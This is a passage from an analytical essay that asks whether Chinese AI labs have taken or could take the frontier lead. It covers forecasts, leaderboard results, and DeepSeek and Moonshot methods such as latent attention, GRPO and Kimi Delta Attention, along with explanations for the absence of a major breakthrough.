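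Video is a harder case. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 debuted in the top three of Arena's video ranking in the week of August 31, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). If a Chinese model took and held first place there, China would be ahead in making videos but still behind in general capability. That would be consistent with Hassabis's claim about the frontier, but it would count against his explanation, because a mindset that stops labs from going beyond what others have done should stop them in video too.

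### What public forecasts have tested

In 2025, Benaich's survey predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, published before the prediction was due to be graded, required the result to cover broad capability rather than "a narrow subtask win" and to survive routine updates to the ranking.

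State of AI Report (2026) counted the prediction as a hit because K3 ranked first in front-end coding, but noted that this was a lead on one task, not overall or lasting supremacy. The prediction's original wording is loose enough to allow that grade, but the result doesn't meet the stricter standard, and K3 had lost the lead by October. The report acknowledges that it grades its own predictions and that this involves judgment. Without K3, it would have had one hit among its ten predictions for the year.

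Other forecasting questions have required less than a lead. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, required only a place at the frontier. *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* used a score that OpenAI had already reported, so a Chinese lab could beat it while trailing newer American models. Polymarket's *will a chinese ai model become 1 by june 30* could be met by a tie for first place on Arena.

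| Forecast | Condition | What it tests | Forecast probability or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018 | A lab in China makes a significant breakthrough | A new method or capability, loosely defined | Graded a hit in 2019 |
| dschwarz and will_aldred | A frontier AI lab in China before 2026 | Being at the frontier | 83%; yes in May 2024 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Top three overall on Arena within a year | Being close to the lead | 30%; yes in January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1 |
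| *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* | Over 25.2% by the end of 2025, verified by Epoch AI | Catching up | 23% at one point during 2025 |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | Overtaking on a major leaderboard | A lead, of unstated length | Graded a hit in 2026 |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | First or tied for first on Arena's text ranking | A lead, however short | About 2% in mid-May |
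| *will a chinese company have the best ai model by december 31* | First on the same ranking at any check during 2026 | A lead, however short | Open until December 31 |

A single day in first place would settle the December question in China's favor, even with a one-point lead, well within Arena's margin of error. None of these forecasts requires a Chinese model to stay ahead, and none covers whether American labs have adopted a Chinese method. A question about adoption would be hard to settle by a fixed date while those labs keep their methods secret. None of the survey's nine predictions for 2027 mentions a Chinese lead.

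## Has any Chinese work already met that standard?

No Chinese model has held a broad and lasting lead, and none has clearly been first with a major new capability. Chinese labs have a stronger record with methods, several of which have spread widely. American companies have said they use at least one, but nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can tell whether their flagship models use any. None of the methods has redirected the field as the transformer did.

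### How latent attention saves memory

A transformer turns each token of a text into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To predict the next token, it compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. It does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. With long texts, this store, called the KV cache, fills up a chip's memory and limits how many users the chip can serve.

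Google researchers had shrunk the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that this doesn't perform as well as standard attention. DeepSeek introduced another solution, multi-head latent attention, in its V2 model in 2024. It compresses the keys and values of all the heads together:

$$c = W_D\,h, \qquad k = W_K\,c, \qquad v = W_V\,c$$

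Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of a token, and $c$ is a much shorter list of numbers. The model stores only $c$ and a small key that records the token's position, and it can reconstruct the keys $k$ and values $v$ from $c$. It learns the matrices $W_D$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ during training, so it also learns which details it can do without.

With latent attention, each layer of DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token instead of the 32,768 that standard attention would need, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the performance of the two methods as comparable. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the whole cache at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which both use Google's sharing method. The cache for a 100,000-token document therefore takes up 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, 33 in the Qwen model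 and 52 in the Llama model.

### GRPO and the recipe for R1

In reinforcement learning, a lab needs to know whether an answer was better than the model usually manages. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict this, and the second model can be as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

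$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three, though labs usually have to generate many more answers per question.

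DeepSeek's first results with GRPO were useful but not dramatic. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The method also has flaws. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The original version also spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its length, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less. *OR Else* (2026) describes a version without this bias. Researchers in Amsterdam had already proposed the basic idea, comparing several answers to the same question, in 2019.

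DeepSeek then used GRPO on a much larger model, the base version of V3, to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. It gave the model problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but showed it no worked examples. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help collect about 800,000 good answers, trained on those, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

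R1 has a stronger claim as a published method than as a new capability, since OpenAI had shown a similar capability four months earlier. OpenAI had kept its algorithm secret, so R1-Zero was the first detailed public evidence that a large model could learn to reason at length from rewards alone. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had published a similar use of checkable rewards in November 2024, but only as a last step after training on many examples. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, and variations on GRPO have since become a research area of their own. Within public research, this is probably the Chinese work that has most changed what other people study, although it showed them how to pursue a direction OpenAI had already set with o1.

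### Sparse attention and DeepSeek V4

Latent attention makes the cache smaller, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. In 2025, DeepSeek added sparse attention. A small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. In a text of a million tokens, a model that selects 2,048 of them applies full attention to 0.2 percent of the text.

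*DeepSeek-V4* combines this with more compression. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and then use the indexer to select which ones to read. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and read all the entries. Every layer also reads the most recent tokens uncompressed so that nearby details don't get lost. With a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as V3.2, the previous model, and 10 percent as much cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

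V4 also changes the shortcuts that ResNet introduced, in which each group of layers adds its result to its input. Researchers at ByteDance had widened the shortcut into several parallel streams and mixed them at each layer with a learned matrix. This improved the models but often made training unstable. If the mixing amplifies a signal by 10 percent at each of 60 layers, the signal grows about 300-fold. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows no negative numbers in the matrix and makes every row and column add up to 1, so the mixing can only average the streams. In DeepSeek's tests on a model with 27 billion parameters, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 43.8 to 48.9 with ByteDance's method and to 51.0 with DeepSeek's. Most of the gain came from ByteDance's idea, but DeepSeek made it stable enough to use in a very large model.

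### Muon and Kimi K3

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's parameters after each training step. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, and Jordan then joined OpenAI. A few directions tend to dominate ordinary updates. If an update has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, Muon makes all three roughly 1, so the model also learns from the weaker ones.

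Jordan's group had tried Muon only on small models. Moonshot made two changes that got it working on large ones and reported in early 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as the usual optimizer. Stanford researchers later tuned both optimizers carefully and found much smaller gains, with a speedup of only about 10 percent on their largest models.

At scale, Muon could also cause the scores from comparing queries and keys to explode. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced QK-Clip to fix this. When the largest score $S$ in a head exceeds a limit $\tau$, QK-Clip multiplies the weights for both queries and keys by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ (jianyuh, 2025, *Read on Kimi-K2*). If the limit is 100 and the score reaches 400, it halves both, and the score falls to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error.

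Kimi K3 contains a bolder change. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size, which according to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, has 128 rows and 128 columns in each head. That takes as much memory as the ordinary keys and values of 64 tokens, however long the text is. For each new token, the model updates the matrix:

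$$S_{\text{new}} = S' + \beta\,(v - S'k)\,k^{\top}$$

$S'$ is the old matrix after fading, and $S'k$ is the value it returns for the key $k$. If this is already the right value $v$, the model makes no correction. Otherwise it corrects part of the error, and $\beta$ sets how much. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on the method, describes KDA as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, which came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole matrix at one rate, while KDA has a separate rate for each part of the key, so it can fade some information and keep the rest.

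The matrix is a running summary, like those in the models that transformers replaced, and it can lose details for the same reason. K3 therefore keeps latent attention in the other 24 layers. Only those layers have a growing cache, so K3's cache is about a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.

K3's other main novelty, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw on earlier layers in different amounts instead of adding them all up equally. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this improves results slightly but consistently, while adding about 4 percent to training cost and 2 percent to running cost.

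In its announcement of Kimi K3, Moonshot claims that the new design and better training data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, which came out a year earlier. Estimates of how fast methods improve across the field range from a little under threefold to fourfold a year. If Moonshot's figure is right, its new methods helped it keep pace with the field but didn't put it ahead.

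### Who uses these methods?

Chinese labs adopt each other's methods quickly, and the record outside China is thinner:

| Method | Earlier work | Other users in China | Users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (DeepSeek) | Google's shared keys and values | Moonshot, Z.ai | Mistral in France, the makers of A.X K1 in South Korea |
| GRPO (DeepSeek) | Averages over several answers, Amsterdam | Alibaba | Microsoft, Nvidia |
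| Sparse attention (DeepSeek) | Sparse transformers, OpenAI, 2019 | Moonshot, Z.ai | |
| mHC (DeepSeek) | ByteDance's parallel streams | Z.ai | |
| Muon at scale (Moonshot) | Muon, United States | DeepSeek | |
| KDA (Moonshot) | Gated DeltaNet, MIT and Nvidia | Z.ai | Academic researchers in Europe |

(The *A.X K1 Technical Report* describes the South Korean model. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers with German and Swiss funding, analyzes KDA and extends it.)

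The best evidence of American use is for GRPO. Microsoft and Nvidia both trained models with it, according to their 2025 reports on Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron. But neither company makes the leading American model, so it remains unproven that GRPO was used to train that model.

The public evidence suggests that latent attention has not met that standard. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 and Meta's Muse Glimmer of August 2026 use Google's sharing method instead. Both companies have plenty of chips, so their choice is only weak evidence of how well latent attention works.

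Muse Glimmer may contain a different Chinese contribution. Raschka lists it as using gated attention, in which the model can turn down a head's output when the head has found nothing relevant. Researchers at Alibaba showed in 2025 that such gates help language models, and their paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Meta could have taken the idea from them, but DeepMind had already put similar gates in AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, in 2021.

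Chinese labs also use ideas from American ones. DeepSeek V4 handles irrelevant attention heads with a technique that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI, and Raschka finds that K3's expert layers are essentially the same as those in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Chinese labs aren't just copying, because almost every method in the table improves on earlier work from outside China, just as the transformer improved on the work before it.

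KDA has the best chance of marking a new direction. According to the model catalogue hfviewer, layers with a fixed-size memory appeared in 29 percent of the new models it added in one quarter of 2026, up from almost none a year earlier, and 23 percent used latent attention. This is weak evidence of what the leading labs do, because the catalogue has no named author and counts every new model equally. If the field does move toward fixed-size memory, Moonshot will share the credit with AI21, an Israeli company that combined it with ordinary attention in a large model in 2024, more than two years before K3.

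### How broad were the leads, and how long did they last?

In July 2026, K3 took first place on Arena's front-end coding board with 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By Arena's formula, a 48-point lead means users would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. Xataka's *El nuevo modelo chino Kimi K3 ya es número uno* reports that K3 led in six of the board's seven categories, though Arena still called the result preliminary. K3 held the lead for less than three months, and by mid-October 13 models had passed it.

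The lead was also narrow in scope. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. K3 was also very large, possibly almost twice the size of Opus 4.8. Scaling01 therefore thinks that beating Opus 4.8 on some tests is weak evidence of how well K3 is designed.

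Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has a weaker case. In June, reviewers praised its agentic work and called it the best open-weight model, but it led only that category, and K3 overtook it in July. Matching Opus 4.8 at agentic work would only mean catching up, and GLM-5.2 fell well short of Opus 4.8 on CAISI's private test of porting software.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in late October, has the strongest results on work tasks so far. The table compares it with the best score among Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using figures that Moonshot published and that appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*:

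| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the three American models |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (questions about office documents) | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects, rating) | 1678 | 1803 |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 65.0 |
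| HLE-Diamond (very hard expert questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 |
| ExploitBench (building cyberattacks) | 74.7 | 100 |

The result on business workflows is the most impressive, because Artificial Analysis keeps that test private. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by more than six points on the same workflows. K3.1 Pro now leads Astra by almost five points. Google's benchmark for building Android apps also supports Moonshot's claims. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro completed 24 percent of the benchmark's 30 long tasks, more than Astra, Fable 5.1 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but less than the 28.7 percent completed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

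Other Chinese models have had similar successes. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals. Chinese labs are therefore at the frontier for some kinds of paid office work, and ahead of it on some tests.

K3.1 Pro did less well on broad rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows it scoring 55 points on the October version of the company's index, fourth among 215 models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that this put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that labs can't train on most of the questions. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model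 Level* (2026), while the scores in Tom's Hardware imply a gap of 18 points. Part of the gap comes from new American models. On Agent Arena, which judges models by how real users' sessions go, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

### Are Chinese labs ahead in video?

Chinese companies have come closest to a lasting lead in video generation. In June 2025, ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 took first place in Artificial Analysis' blind comparisons, ahead of Google's Veo 3, for both videos made from text and videos made from a picture. By December, an American model, Runway's Gen-4.5, led the ranking for videos made from text, so ByteDance's lead in that category lasted half a year at most.

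A later version of Seedance drew more attention in early 2026. Gul writes that after a realistic clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise went viral, the major studios threatened legal action and ByteDance paused the worldwide release. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 is also near the top of Arena's ranking, and Chinese companies have now been at the front of this field for more than a year.

Seedance improved on a kind of product that already existed, though. OpenAI's Sora had shown convincing videos up to a minute long in February 2024. ByteDance may also have an unusual advantage in training data, since it owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Still, its success counts against Hassabis's explanation.

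### Why hasn't there been a bigger breakthrough?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had made a similar diagnosis to Hassabis's a year and a half earlier. In July 2024, he told the Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌) that people often put the gap with the United States at one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. He thought Chinese companies had enough money but lacked confidence and the experience of organizing talented people to innovate. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, similarly said in January 2026 that Chinese researchers quickly take up anything shown to work, but that too few of them want to risk trying a new paradigm.

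Liang and Yao both run research in China, so their agreement with Hassabis is some evidence for his view. But Liang also described an example at DeepSeek of the exploratory research Hassabis says Chinese labs lack. Latent attention began as one young researcher's own idea, and DeepSeek gave him a team, which needed months to make it work.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba put more weight on compute. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leaders in three to five years, and called even that optimistic. He said American labs could put huge amounts of compute into research on next-generation models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. His estimate works out to at most about 4 to 7 percent a year. The methods described above don't contradict it, because it is about companies overtaking the leaders, not about inventing something important.

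Chinese labs' inventions fit Lin's explanation better than Hassabis's. Latent attention, GRPO, sparse attention and KDA all save memory or computation, and Raschka sees Attention Residuals as the only new component of K3 that isn't there for efficiency. Labs that are short of chips have a strong reason to look for ways to use fewer, and can't run many large experiments with uncertain benefits. Moonshot also scaled up a design almost 60-fold after testing it at 48 billion parameters, even though a failed training run would have been a serious setback. If a timid research culture were the main obstacle, one would expect labs to avoid such risks and produce few new designs of any sort.

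Commercial pressure makes the shortage worse. Less than two days after K3's launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was running out of computing capacity, and NDTV cites a report that the company was preparing to go public. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research, so it has had less need to earn revenue, and it invented four of the six methods in the table above. But Moonshot has investors and invented the other two, so commercial pressure can't be decisive.

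Talent is harder to separate from the other factors. Qian reports that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, but she also says the chip shortage is one reason talent stays in the United States.

Limited compute seems to me a poor explanation only for the absence of the largest kind of idea, such as the transformer. Eight people developed the transformer, and its first version trained on eight chips in three and a half days. A Chinese lab has enough compute to do that many times over. But ideas of that size are so rare that nine years without a Chinese one need no special explanation.

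### Do many labs make a breakthrough likelier?

Gul argues that different Chinese companies might take the lead in different areas, as ByteDance did in video, so people waiting for one company to beat OpenAI or Anthropic at everything may be watching for the wrong event. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, so the failure of one or two would hardly matter. Some are unexpected, such as Meituan, a food delivery company whose June 2026 model reached the top three on OpenRouter by the end of that month.

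Many labs with small chances of a breakthrough can together be more likely to produce one than a few labs with larger chances. If three American labs each have a 10 percent chance in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. For twelve Chinese labs with a 3 percent chance each, it is 31 percent. But this assumes that the labs try different things. If all twelve follow the same American leader, they will mostly run similar experiments and miss the same ideas. They also have to share a smaller supply of chips. If that cuts each lab's chance to 1 percent, the total falls to 11 percent.

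Chinese labs partly make up for being scattered by publishing so much. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's latent attention, sparse attention and mHC, and K3.1 Pro adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention only months after K3 came out. A good idea at one lab therefore soon helps the others. But American labs can read the same papers, and they have more chips for testing the ideas.
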